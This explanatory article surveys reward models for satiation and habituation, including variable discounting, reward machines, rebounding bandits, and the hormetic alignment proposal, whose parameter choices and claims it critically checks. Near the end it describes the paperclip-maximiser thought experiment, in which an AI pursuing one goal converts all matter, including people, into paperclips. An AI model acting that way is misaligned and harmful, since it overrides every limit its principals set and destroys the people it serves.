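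U(now) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · expected U(next)

Γ can be above 1 for some actions. Suppose the walker on the high path trips half the time, lands on the middle path and immediately jumps down. With Γ = 1.2 for the high step, the utility U of trying to stay high satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. U is finite because the walker is practically certain to trip eventually.

Pitis also proves an important limit to the case against a fixed discount. If an optimal policy exists under his axioms, then for any fixed γ below 1 there is a reward under which the same policy is optimal. In the cliff example, jumping down from the high path is optimal under that reward, as it should be. But the reward makes mistakes in ranking worse policies, which matters for agents that haven't found the best one. The designer also has to know the optimal utilities to construct it. The cliff example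 uses invented numbers, so it shows only that rational preferences could require a variable discount, not that anyone's do.

A variable discount can imitate some satiation without any memory. Suppose each pizza slice has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.7. Four slices in a row then contribute 10, 7, 4.9 and 3.4 to the total. If each hour of waiting has a discount of about 1.09, a four-hour gap restores the full value, so four slices spaced four hours apart total 40. But eating a slice also reduces the value of everything that follows by 30%, including a phone call from a friend. The eater's preference between a slice and a salad never changes, because both lose the same share of their value. An agent that could wait indefinitely would also gain by repeatedly postponing its first slice, which violates the requirement that the effect of the distant future fade.

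### Two people with different discount factors

A later paper by Pitis, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), shows that an agent can need memory even when the people it serves don't get tired of anything. Pitis imagines a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, and the robot gives them equal weight at the start.

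| Day | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Average | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 99.7% |

No single discount factor reproduces the averages. A factor of 0.7 matches day 1 but gives 0.49 on day 2, not 0.53.

Now suppose the robot can do one thing each day. It can make repairs, worth 0.3 to Alice and nothing to Bob, or play games, worth 0.5 to Bob and nothing to Alice. (These are Pitis's numbers for a single agent torn between work and play, which he calls the Procrastinator's Peril.) Judged on day 0, the plans are worth:

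| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Games forever | 1.00 |
| Repairs forever | 3.00 |
| Games for one day, then repairs | 3.20 |
| Games for two days, then repairs | 3.18 |

The robot plays games on day 0 and plans to start repairs on day 1. If it gives Alice and Bob equal weight again each morning, it faces the same figures and postpones the repairs again. It then plays games forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

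The robot can avoid this by remembering how the weights have shifted. On day 1, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. Starting repairs is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and another day of games followed by repairs is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the robot starts the repairs as planned.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the joint preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and to be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the joint value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values. If two plans for tomorrow differ in value only for Alice, the difference is multiplied by her discount factor, 0.9, when the plans are valued today. If they differ only for Bob, it is multiplied by 0.5. A joint reward with constant weights has to use the same factor in both cases,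 so it can meet the conditions only if Alice and Bob discount at the same rate.

The conflict goes away if the weights can depend on history. At each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. Moghimi and colleagues' Atari agent reweights its Q-values in the same way. The agent has to store at most one extra number per person, whereas storing whole histories would take a number of states that grows exponentially with their length. If the discount factors are constant, the agent only needs to track the time, because the weights on day t are 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ. It needs to store the running products only when the discounts depend on what happens.

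This consistency leaves Bob with only 0.3% of the weight by day 10. Pitis sees such lasting control by the first day's preferences as a reason not to require perfect consistency. He suggests *historical discounting*, in which the weights move part of the way back towards their starting values at every step. If they move slowly enough, the robot still plays games once and then makes repairs, but the preferences of day 0 gradually lose influence.

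### Reward machines

The useful memory for the robot was a pair of weights, but often it is a stage in a sequence. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to write such memory into a reward. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, and rules that determine the next internal state and the reward after each event. A separate *labelling function* turns the agent's raw experience, such as a camera image, into events like "dessert eaten".

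Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, give the example of a machine that pays 1 only if someone eats dessert after the main course. A simple version needs two internal states, "no main course yet" and "main course eaten", plus an end state. If an impatient diner eats dessert, then the main course, then dessert again, the machine runs as follows:

| Event | Internal state before | Internal state after | Reward |
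|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | No main course yet | No main course yet | 0 |
| Main course | No main course yet | Main course eaten | 0 |
| Dessert | Main course eaten | End | 1 |

The two desserts may look identical to the agent, even though the first gets a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. Adding the machine's internal state to what the agent observes makes the reward Markov, as the hour counter did for the pizza. The agent can also learn faster if it knows the machine's rules, because after serving one dessert it can work out what reward the same action would have received in the other internal state, and learn from both cases.

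A reward machine can distinguish only a finite number of histories from one another. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it therefore can't count how many times an agent has reached a state if the count has no upper limit. For habituation, a limited count may be good enough. A machine could track zero to five recent slices and zero to four hours since the last one with 6 × 5 = 30 internal states. A tally that fades gradually is harder to represent because it can have up to 2ⁿ values after n steps, which is over a million for n = 20, so the designer would have to round it.

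Ordinary reward machines also can't represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner whose ore varies in purity and market price, and replaces the fixed rewards with probability distributions.

### The cost of remembering

Designers can add any finite summary of the past to the state, but every addition makes the learning problem larger. If an agent keeps a table with one row per state, a satiation tally with ten levels multiplies the number of rows by 10, and separate tallies for five behaviours multiply it by 100,000. Neural networks don't need a row for every combination, but they still need enough varied experience to learn how each tally matters.

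*Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026), which uses augmentation to plan measurements, describes the extra work as bookkeeping. Its running total is a symmetric matrix, which adds d(d + 1)/2 numbers for a state with d dimensions, or 55 if d = 10. The standard planning equations then work unchanged. The paper's rule of thumb for deciding what to add is to list every quantity in the reward formula that depends on past actions, such as a cumulative cost, and add a running total for each. This helps once the formula exists, but the designer can't use it to work out which parts of the past matter to the people the agent serves.

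*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* gives a precise answer in theory. It merges two histories into one state if they lead to the same current surroundings, if every plan for the future is equally good after either, and if both statements remain true after any further event that the histories share. The result is the smallest state that can support step-by-step evaluation of the person's preferences. It can be very small. Suppose someone enjoys consumption c only to the extent that it exceeds a habit level z, which moves part of the way towards c each period:

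new z = αz + (1 − α)c

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the habit changes. The person's preferences depend on their history only through z, however long that history is. The agent may need to remember more than z if past events also limit what it can do next, for instance by using up a budget.

To find the smallest state in this way, a designer would need to know how the person evaluates every possible future after every possible past, and no one can ask that many questions. In practice, the designer guesses a summary of the past or tries to learn one from human judgements.

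## How can falling and recovering value be written as equations?

Several models from economics and computer science assume that an agent should keep a tally that rises with each use of an option and fades between uses. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) adds this tally to a *multi-armed bandit*, the standard model of repeated choice from a fixed set of options. One of the paper's examples is a playlist whose listener enjoys a song less after several plays in a row and more again after a break.

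Each option has a base reward b and a satiation level s, which is 0 until the first use. Choosing the option gives

reward = b − λs

where λ sets how strongly satiation lowers the reward. At every step, satiation changes by the rule

next s = ρ · (s + u) + noise

Here u is 1 if the agent has just chosen the option and 0 if it hasn't. The retention factor ρ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of satiation that remains after one step. The noise represents influences outside the model.

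Without noise, and with b = 1, λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the model gives these rewards to an agent that always chooses the same option and to one that alternates between two identical options:

| Step | Same option: s | Same option: reward | Alternating: s | Alternating: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
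| 5 | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.313 | 0.844 |
| Long run | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.833 |

Under the rule, constant use brings s to a steady value when s = ρ(s + 1), so s = ρ/(1 − ρ) = 1 and the long-run reward is 0.5. With alternation, satiation fades for two steps between uses, so s = ρ²/(1 − ρ²) = 1/3 and the reward is about 0.83. Rotating among three identical options would raise it to about 0.93.

This tally fits the pizza example better than the hour counter did. Suppose a step lasts ten minutes, b = 10, λ = 10/3 and ρ = 0.9. Slices eaten in consecutive steps are worth 10, 7, 4.3, 1.9 and −0.3. The first four total about 23, and four slices spaced four hours apart total about 39, close to the eater's totals of 22 and 40. Unlike the counter's score, this reward turns negative at the fifth slice. The fit can't be exact, because the value to the eater falls by 3 with each slice, while the model's drops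 always shrink (they are λρ, λρ², λρ³ and so on).

An older economic model can match both totals exactly. In *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, Manel Baucells and Rakesh Sarin value consumption by the utility it adds on top of what remains from past consumption. If s earlier slices still count, the next one is worth f(s + 1) − f(s), where f is a curve with diminishing returns. At breakfast all the earlier slices count, so the total is 22. After four hours none of them do, so each slice is worth 10. When the gaps between uses are long, the model is the same as ordinary discounted utility.

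### Planning around recovery

A *greedy* agent always takes the option with the highest reward at that moment. Leqi and colleagues prove that this is the best policy if all options have the same b, λ and ρ and there is no noise. In that case, the agent cycles through the options in order and doesn't need to know b, λ or ρ.

When options have different base rewards, a greedy agent can lower its total reward by repeating the better option too often. Suppose option A has a base reward of 1.875 and option B has one of 1, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5 for both, and the agent has four choices to make. A greedy agent takes A three times, for 1.875, 1.375 and 1.125, and then gets 1 from either option, for a total of 5.375. If it takes B at the third step instead, it gets 0.125 less at that step, but A's reward recovers to 1.5 by the fourth step, and taking A then brings the total to 5.75.

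The best plan for a long period is hard to compute because the number of possible satiation levels grows exponentially with the number of steps. Leqi and colleagues therefore have the agent plan a few steps at a time. In a simulation with five options and 30 steps, computing the full plan took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of 1 to 15 steps took under 2 seconds and earned a similar total reward.

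They also prove that planning in blocks loses at most about λρ/(1 − ρ)² in reward per block, using the largest λ and ρ among the options. For λ = ρ = 0.5 this limit is 1 per block, so an agent that plans 100 steps in blocks of ten loses at most 10. With the same λ but ρ = 0.9, the limit is 45 per block, or 450 in total, although even an agent that never satiated anyone could earn only 100 (with b = 1). The guarantee is therefore informative only when recovery is fast, but the actual loss may be much smaller than the limit.

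### Learning the rates

The agent usually has to learn λ and ρ from experience. Leqi and colleagues' algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, begins by choosing each option many times in a row. The first reward reveals b, since there is no satiation yet. Every later reward falls short of b by some amount x = λs, and successive shortfalls lie on a straight line, apart from noise:

next x = ρx + λρ

With the numbers from the first example, the shortfalls are 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.438, and each one after the first is half the previous one, plus 0.25. The algorithm fits the line by least squares, takes the slope as ρ, and divides the intercept by the slope to get λ. The errors in both shrink in proportion to 1/√n after n repetitions, so halving them takes four times as much data.

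This procedure would be unpleasant for a real listener, because with five songs and 1,000 plays, the algorithm would start by playing each song about 20 times in a row. It also relies on the first reward being an exact measurement of b, but star ratings and clicks aren't exact. Leqi and colleagues suggest future work on methods that don't need evenly spaced repetitions and on satiation that spreads between similar options. In the present model, getting sick of one pizzeria doesn't make someone any less keen on the one next door.

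The algorithm's success is measured by its *regret*, the amount by which its reward falls short of a benchmark. For each block of steps, the benchmark is the best fixed sequence of choices that starts from the satiation levels the algorithm has produced so far. Over T steps with K options, the regret grows no faster than √K · T^(2/3) · log T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. Simulations with T between 60 and 400 were consistent with the exponent of 2/3. The benchmark doesn't count reward lost because of choices in earlier blocks, so if the algorithm has already made a listener tired of their favourite song, it is compared only with the best sequence for a listener who is tired of that song.

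### Habituation to messages and adverts

Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, started from a similar problem. A person who sees the same advert or health message too often stops responding to it, and the response comes back after a break. They call their model ROGUE, for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". Each option has a state x, which in the simplest case is a single number:

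next x = A·x + B·u + K, kept within fixed limits

As before, u is 1 if the agent has just chosen the option. The expected reward can be any bounded function of x and an unknown constant θ, as long as small changes in either have small effects.

In one of the simulated options, A = 0.6, B = −1 and K = 0.5, and x stays between 0 and 1. At x = 1, the option has a 69% chance of paying out. One use lowers x to 0.1 and the chance to 56%. If the agent then leaves the option alone, x recovers fully in three steps, rising to 0.56, 0.84 and then 1.

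The limits on x cap habituation. Rebounding bandits have no such cap on satiation, although it levels off on average. Mintz and colleagues assume that A, B and K are known, and they estimate θ and the starting value of x. Leqi and colleagues estimate the rates themselves.

ROGUE's algorithm tries each option once. At each later step, it estimates which parameter values make the rewards so far most probable, calculates the highest plausible reward for each option, and chooses the option with the highest result. Under suitable conditions, its regret grows only with the logarithm of T, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 raises the guaranteed limit on regret by about a third. This growth is much slower than T^(2/3), but the two results measure regret against different benchmarks. Leqi and colleagues class Mintz's measure as a one-step benchmark and warn that low regret on it does not imply a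 high total reward, because an agent may gain more by waiting for an option to recover.

In a simulation with two options and 20,000 choices, a standard algorithm that assumes fixed rewards settled on one option and fell steadily behind. Two algorithms designed for changing rewards did worse than choosing at random. One used only recent results and the other gave them extra weight, but both treat changes as rare events that don't depend on the agent's choices. ROGUE's algorithm did much better than all of them. (The experiments used a tuned version, which doesn't have the logarithmic guarantee.)

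The second simulation drew on a five-month trial of a weight-loss app, in which 30 participants received one of five kinds of message each day. Mintz and colleagues fitted their model to the participants' step counts and then simulated 1,000 daily messages for each person, a period several times longer than the trial. In the simulation, their algorithm produced about 1,000 more steps a day than the next best one. However, the simulated patients followed the same model that the algorithm assumes, and no real patient received messages chosen by the algorithm. Everyone in the trial also got the same message on the same day, so it is hard to separate the effect of a message from that of the weather or the day of the week. The simulated gain is a reason to test the algorithm in a trial, but it doesn't show a health benefit.

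### How long recovery takes

Golfers provide better evidence that value also recovers outside simulations. *Intertemporal effects of consumption and their implications for demand elasticity estimates* (Hartmann, 2006) fitted a model in which playing a round temporarily lowers the value of further rounds. For the median golfer, the value took 32 days to return to its original level. It took 19 days or less for a quarter of golfers and 43 days or more for another quarter.

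In the rebounding model, satiation never quite disappears, so converting these times into ρ requires a cut-off. If recovery means that 95% of the satiation has gone, ρ is about 0.91 per day for the median golfer, 0.85 for the one who recovers faster and 0.93 for the one who recovers more slowly. A system that used a single rate for everybody would therefore offer some people another round too early and others too late.

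Hartmann also found that golfers plan for the effect. A temporary discount leads some of them to play now instead of later, so a seller who counts only the extra rounds during the discount overestimates their price sensitivity by about 10%. An online service could make the same mistake by counting the extra use after a notification but not the use that the notification displaced. However, Hartmann inferred the recovery times from demand rather than from golfers' reports of how much they enjoyed each round, so the times depend on the fitted model.

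### Separate rates for tiring and recovering

In the rebounding model, ρ determines how fast satiation both builds up and fades. *Taste for Variety* (Puig, 2022) argues that the two rates need not be linked. Someone might tire of oysters quickly and take a long time to want them again, but tire of chocolate slowly and recover fast.

In Puig's *history-discounted utility* model, each use of an option multiplies its value by a satiation factor, and each step without use divides the value by a recovery factor, up to the original value. Suppose an option is worth 10 and both factors are 0.8. After one use it is worth 8, and after two uses 6.4. One step of rest brings it back to 8, and a second brings it back to 10. A recovery factor of 0.9 would slow recovery without changing the effect of use.

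The basic model is multiplicative, so the value of a good can approach zero but never fall below it. This means it can't represent a fifth slice of pizza worth −2. Puig offers an extension in which too much of a good becomes bad.

Another of Puig's examples shows an agent doing nothing on purpose. Options a, b and c are worth 5, 4 and 3, the satiation factor is 0.42 and the recovery factor is 0.75. There is also an ordinary time discount of 0.95 per step. Over nine steps, the best plan is

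a, b, c, nothing, a, b, c, b, a

At the fourth step, the value of a has recovered to 3.73, but waiting one more step raises it to 4.98 and lets b and c recover too. The plan has a discounted total of 25.7, compared with 23.6 for taking the best available option at every step.

In a rebounding bandit, an agent can also increase its average reward by resting, if it is allowed to do nothing. With b = 1, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, an agent that has only one option and uses it at every step eventually receives 0.1 per step. If it uses the option every other step, it receives 0.7 per use, or 0.35 per step.

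Puig also shows how to separate satiation from time discounting in principle. He assumes that, whatever a person has consumed before, some sum of money would exactly compensate them for giving up the next item, and that people don't get tired of money. If someone wants $10 to give up an Italian dinner, but only $8 the day after eating one, the difference reflects satiation (assuming that the value of money is roughly proportional to the amount). Each sum would be paid on the day of the dinner it replaces, so the time discount doesn't affect the comparison. Replacing every item with its compensation turns a consumption plan into a series of payments, and the person's choices between such series reveal the discount. The result is theoretical, and Puig's paper doesn't fit the model to anyone's choices.

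### Habituation as a comparison with expectations

In the models so far, an option loses value because the agent has used it recently. An option can also lose value because a person has come to expect it. *Predicting utility under satiation and habituation* adds both effects to discounted utility, each with its own state variable. It attributes the *hedonic treadmill*, people's tendency to end up about as satisfied as before when their lives improve, to errors in predicting and planning for these effects.

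Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether this kind of habituation could help an agent learn. They distinguish the objective reward r, which defines the task, from a subjective reward, which the agent learns from:

subjective reward = w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − A)

Q is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, so the second term shrinks as the agent comes to expect the reward. A is a fixed *aspiration level* that the designer chooses, and the third term is negative whenever the reward falls below it. The designer also sets the weights, each between 0 and 1.

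The effect is easiest to see in an agent that has found food worth 1 per step and can stay there indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, an ordinary agent's estimate for the food's location rises to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the agent only compares the reward with an aspiration level of 0.95, each step counts for 0.05 and the estimate rises to 5. With the expectation and aspiration terms together, each with a weight of 1, the estimate must satisfy

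Q = (1 − Q) + (1 − 0.95) + 0.99Q

so it settles at 1.05/1.01, or about 1.04.

If the food then moves, the ordinary agent's first visit to the empty location gives a prediction error of −1. This is only 1% of its estimate of 100, so it keeps returning for a long time. The agent with an aspiration level also has an error of −1, but this is 20% of its estimate. The agent with both terms has an error of about −2, almost twice its estimate, and soon looks elsewhere.

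Dubey and colleagues ran these agents in a grid of 7 × 7 squares containing walls, food and hazards. The table shows the average total objective reward:

| Task | Ordinary reward | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in place and the agent can remain there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
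| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The rows are not comparable because the agents had different numbers of steps. Most of the benefit came from the aspiration level. It gives a negative value to every empty square the agent has visited, while unvisited squares stay at zero, so the agent explores. Expectations made little difference when the food stayed in place but helped a lot when it moved.

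Adding expectations also corrected a fault in the aspiration-only agent. In a larger grid with sparser rewards, that agent earned 103, while the agent with both terms earned 130. In a simpler version, where the agent returned to the start after each meal, the aspiration-only agent began to avoid the food because it had visited the start so often that the start's estimated value became very low. From a square next to the food, the agent took three steps to reach it instead of one.

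When ten options had almost the same payoff, an aspiration level also lowered the agent's subjective reward throughout, without improving its choices. When payoffs changed constantly, an agent with a fixed aspiration level earned less than one using the ordinary reward (30,880 against 32,220). An agent whose aspiration level kept rising earned the most (34,609), but its subjective reward kept falling. Dubey and colleagues use subjective reward as a rough stand-in for happiness, and by that measure the most successful agents were usually somewhat unhappy.

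The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the new rewards, because the researchers searched for the best weights and aspiration level for each task, which a designer couldn't do in an unfamiliar environment. The agents otherwise explored by making occasional random moves, a weak method when rewards are sparse. In a bandit task with stable payoffs, an established exploration algorithm earned 4,876, while the best agent with an aspiration level earned 4,796.

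For these agents, reward also doesn't recover with time. The estimate Q changes only when the agent takes the action, so food is no more rewarding after a thousand steps away from it. The designer's objective is still the plain sum of r, in which the hundredth meal counts as much as the first. Habituation in this sense is a training aid, whereas the satiation models represent a person's growing preference for something else.

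### When discounting hides a delayed cost

Discounting and satiation can work against each other, because the benefit of a use comes immediately and the cost is spread over later steps. Suppose an act is worth +1 now and −0.1 in each of the next 15 steps. (Opponent-process theory in psychology describes effects of this shape, in which a brief response gives way to a weaker and longer one of opposite sign.) The plain total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the act isn't worth doing. With γ = 0.9, the total is

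1 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁵) ≈ 1 − 0.71 = +0.29

and the agent does it. The sign changes at a γ of about 0.947. At γ = 0.9, the act would be worth doing even if the cost of 0.1 per step lasted forever, because the discounted cost could never exceed 0.9.

An agent that can repeat the act will do so at every step, since each repetition adds 0.29 to its discounted total. From the sixteenth step onwards, it receives 1 − 15 × 0.1 = −0.5 per step. Exponential discounting makes the agent time-consistent, but that doesn't prevent this outcome, because repeating the act still looks best to the agent at each step.

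The same thing happens in a rebounding bandit, where using an option lowers the reward for using it again n steps later by λρⁿ. If the agent uses the option at every later step, one use reduces later rewards by a total of λρ/(1 − ρ), but a discounting agent counts only λγρ/(1 − γρ). With γ = 0.9, it counts 82% of the total reduction if ρ = 0.5, but only 31% if ρ = 0.95. Raising γ to 0.99 increases that 31% to 83%. The share counted depends on how long recovery takes compared with the agent's effective horizon, so a γ that works for songs may be too low for golf.

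Discounting also makes an agent less willing to rest. In Puig's nine-step example, skipping the fourth step is worthwhile with a discount of 0.95. With a discount of 0.7, the same plan would be worth 12.0, less than the 12.3 from taking the best available option every time.

A designer can prevent discounting from shrinking the penalty for later discomfort by subtracting the full penalty at the time of the act, which then scores −0.5 for any γ. This makes sense if the designer chose γ to keep training stable. But if γ is meant to reflect how much the user cares about later discomfort, the discounted score of +0.29 is the user's own valuation, and subtracting the full penalty overrides it.

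## How does hormetic alignment set limits on repeated behaviour?

*Hormetic alignment* is a proposal by Henry and colleagues for calculating how often an AI agent should repeat a behaviour that brings a short benefit followed by a longer, weaker negative effect. The name comes from *hormesis*, a toxicology term for when something helps in small doses and harms in large ones. Coffee may be an example. Henry and colleagues cite a review of 12 observational studies that linked drinking up to 600 mL a day to a lower risk of depression, and drinking more to a higher risk.

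In hormetic alignment, each repetition of a behaviour counts as a dose. The *hormetic apex* is the rate or number of repetitions with the greatest total benefit. The *hormetic limit* is the rate or number beyond which the total benefit is zero or negative.

Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) called the method HALO ("Hormetic ALignment via Opponent processes") in the preprint of *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*. The journal version of October 2025 drops the acronym and presents the method as an addition to other alignment techniques, but has the same equations and results.

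### Opponent processes

The psychology behind the method comes from *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, in which Solomon and Corbit (1974) proposed that the nervous system automatically opposes strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant. An event causes a quick response, the a-process, which causes a slower response of opposite sign, the b-process. The person feels the difference between the two. When the event ends, the a-process soon stops but the b-process lingers, so the feeling swings past neutral before returning to it.

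One of Solomon and Corbit's examples is the heart rate of dogs that received electric shocks. During the first few shocks it rose, in some dogs by 150 beats a minute. Afterwards it often dropped 20 to 30 beats below normal and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions the rise had almost disappeared, while the drop sometimes exceeded 50 beats and lasted two to five minutes. They concluded that use strengthens the b-process and disuse weakens it, which would explain both habituation and recovery.

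The same theory implies that repetition can make an experience better. First-time parachutists are often terrified during the jump and look stunned after landing. Experienced parachutists are tense or eager beforehand and may feel exhilarated for hours afterwards. Solomon (1980) summed this up in the subtitle of *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, "The Costs of Pleasure and the Benefits ...".

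The theory therefore predicts a growing negative effect only for events that are pleasant at first. Henry and colleagues think it plausible that every behaviour has a hormetic limit, but opponent processes alone don't support that. For generosity, they argue instead that there is a limit because a very generous agent runs out of things to give.

### The six equations

The model is an adaptation of one from Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Posology*. It uses equations that pharmacologists apply to drugs, which describe how a substance passes through the body and what effect it has there. With the default settings, and with time in minutes, the equations are:

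1. dD/dt = −D
2. dA/dt = D − 0.02·A
3. dB/dt = 0.02·A − 0.004·B
4. da/dt = A²/(1 + A²) − a
5. db/dt = 3B²/(M² + B²) − b
6. dH/dt = a − b − H

Each left-hand side is the rate at which a quantity changes. D is the dose, and making one paperclip adds 1 to it. Within minutes the dose drains into A, the level of a hypothetical substance behind the a-process. A has a half-life of about 35 minutes and drains into B, the corresponding level for the b-process. B has a half-life of nearly three hours and peaks about 100 minutes after a single paperclip.

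Equations 4 and 5 turn these levels into effects, a and b. Each effect grows slowly at first, then faster, then levels off, at 1 for a and 3 for b. M, which the papers call EC50b, is the level of B that produces half of the maximum b, so a larger M means a weaker b-process. H is the resulting feeling, measured in "hedons", which are positive for pleasure and negative for pain. The total utility of a series of acts is the area under H over time, without discounting.

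With M = 12.4, the pleasant effect of a single clip has an area of about 17 and the unpleasant effect an area of about 2, so one clip is worth making. Repetition changes this because B fades more slowly than A and so builds up more, and because doubling B at low levels roughly quadruples b, while a can never exceed 1. If the effects were proportional to the levels, ten clips would always have ten times the total of one, and no hormetic limit could appear.

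In the default model, B falls by more than 99% in a day, so behaviour on one day has almost no effect on B the next. Solomon and Corbit describe b-processes that grow stronger over weeks of opiate use and take months to fade. The model cannot represent this because its settings are fixed, and they would have to change with use.

### Two analyses for one office

The demonstration concerns an AI agent that makes paperclips for an office of ten people. In one scenario the office needs a steady supply of 0.015 clips a minute, or roughly one an hour. *Behavioural frequency response analysis* assumes that the agent works at a constant rate forever and finds the value at which H settles. At a rate of f clips a minute, A settles at f/0.02 and B at f/0.004, so

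H = (f/0.02)²/[1 + (f/0.02)²] − 3(f/0.004)²/[M² + (f/0.004)²]

Henry and colleagues adjusted M until this curve peaked at the rate the office needed. They report an apex of 0.015 clips a minute and a limit of about 0.025, or one clip every 40 minutes.

In the other scenario, the office occasionally needs a batch of five clips. *Behavioural count response analysis* fixes the interval between clips and varies their number. H never settles in this case, so the researchers simulated the equations and measured the area under H. They report an apex of 5 clips and a limit of 12. After a batch, the agent should wait until the levels have recovered, but the simulation covers only one batch.

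Every increase beyond the apex lowers the total benefit, until at the hormetic limit the office is no better off than if the agent had made no clips. The agent should therefore aim for the apex, as Henry and colleagues intend. They treat the gap between the apex and the limit as a margin for error, and suggest starting with a lower limit and raising it as trust in the model grows.

### Two settings that appear to be swapped

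Both versions of the paper give M = 9.2 for the steady supply and M = 12.4 for the batch, but those values don't match the reported results. In the table below, the first two rows are new calculations from the published formula, and the last row contains the figures Henry and colleagues report.

| Setting | Apex (clips a minute) | Limit (clips a minute) | H at the apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 9.2, as stated for this case | 0.0060 | 0.0088 | 0.005 |
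| M = 12.4, as stated for the batch | 0.0150 | 0.0251 | 0.109 |
| Reported result | 0.015 | 0.025 | – |

The mismatch appears at the intended rate of 0.015, where the first term of the formula is 0.36. With M = 12.4, the second term is 0.25, so H is 0.11. With M = 9.2, the second term is 0.43, so H is −0.07 and the supposedly ideal rate does more harm than good.

The batch case also suggests that the two values of M were swapped. The default gap between clips in the preprint's code is 50 minutes. With that gap and M = 9.2, a rough calculation gives an apex of 5 clips and a limit of about 12, as reported. With M = 12.4 there would be no limit, because one clip every 50 minutes is 0.02 a minute, which is below the limit for steady production.

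The swap doesn't affect the idea behind the method. But a developer who copied M = 9.2 from the text to regulate a steady supply would get a limit about a third as high as intended.

With a gap of 50 minutes, a batch of five clips takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to make, which is slow for what the paper calls a high-frequency burst. If all five arrived at once, the total with M = 9.2 would be slightly below zero. A limit on the number of clips therefore means little unless the spacing is also known.

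The formula for steady production is approximate because it replaces fluctuating levels with their averages. In the full model, A jumps by about 1 after each clip and then fades. For M = 12.4, the approximation makes little difference. Treating each clip as a separate event moves the apex to about 0.0135 and the limit to about 0.024.

The difference is large for M = 8, where the formula gives a negative H at every rate. This suggests that the agent should never make a clip, although a single clip has a total of about +12. Henry and colleagues note that their simulated curves lie slightly above the formula's, which they attribute to the simulation stopping before the slow b-processes have finished. Averaging can also create a gap between the simulated curves and the formula's.

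### Extending the limits to other behaviours

A person has to choose the settings for a few *seed behaviours*, such as making paperclips. The agent stores them in a database and uses them to estimate settings for other behaviours, in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent evaluates its surroundings and proposes several actions.
2. It searches the database for similar behaviours. If it finds any, it bases the new action's settings on how close they are. Otherwise it asks a person.
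3. It calculates an apex and a limit for each action over a chosen period, and adds the new settings to the database.
4. It carries out the action with the best combination of apex and limit, and then starts again.

The result is what Henry and colleagues call a *behavioural value space*, in which each behaviour's position represents its settings. They suggest using only a few settings, so that the outcomes stay predictable. These could include M, which changes the limit, and the rate at which H fades, which makes the benefits and harms larger or smaller without moving the limit. A relatively weak AI model could fill the database with human help, and a stronger one could then generalise from it to behaviours that the weaker model can't judge.

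The paper doesn't define the "best combination" of apex and limit, so it isn't clear how the agent should choose between an action with a high apex and a low limit and one with a low apex and a high limit. The cycle also has no explicit step for carrying the current levels of A and B into the next round. Without those levels, an agent that had just made ten clips would evaluate the eleventh as if it were the first. State augmentation would fix this by adding a few numbers per behaviour to the state.

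The search for similar behaviours is probably the hardest part. A reminder to take medicine and a reminder about a sale may look alike to a program, but people are likely to tire of them at different rates. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours that differ only in context may be hard to tell apart. They want the agent to raise an error and involve a person when a behaviour is clearly unfamiliar, but they call choosing the threshold a complex challenge. The agent also adds its estimates to the same database as the human values, so it could base later estimates on a bad one. The paper doesn't test whether behaviours that look similar have similar settings.

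### Does this solve the paperclip problem?

In the *paperclip maximiser* thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Henry and colleagues write in their abstract that hormetic alignment "solves" this scenario. Their evidence is a simulation of the six equations. They did not train an agent with the equations or let one choose its own actions.

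The researchers also chose 0.015 clips a minute as the office's need and set M to match, rather than deriving the need from the equations. A rule of at most 36 clips a day would impose the same average ceiling as the limit of 0.025 a minute. The model adds a limit that depends on timing and recovery, and a common scale for different behaviours. These additions are useful only if the model's settings describe real people.

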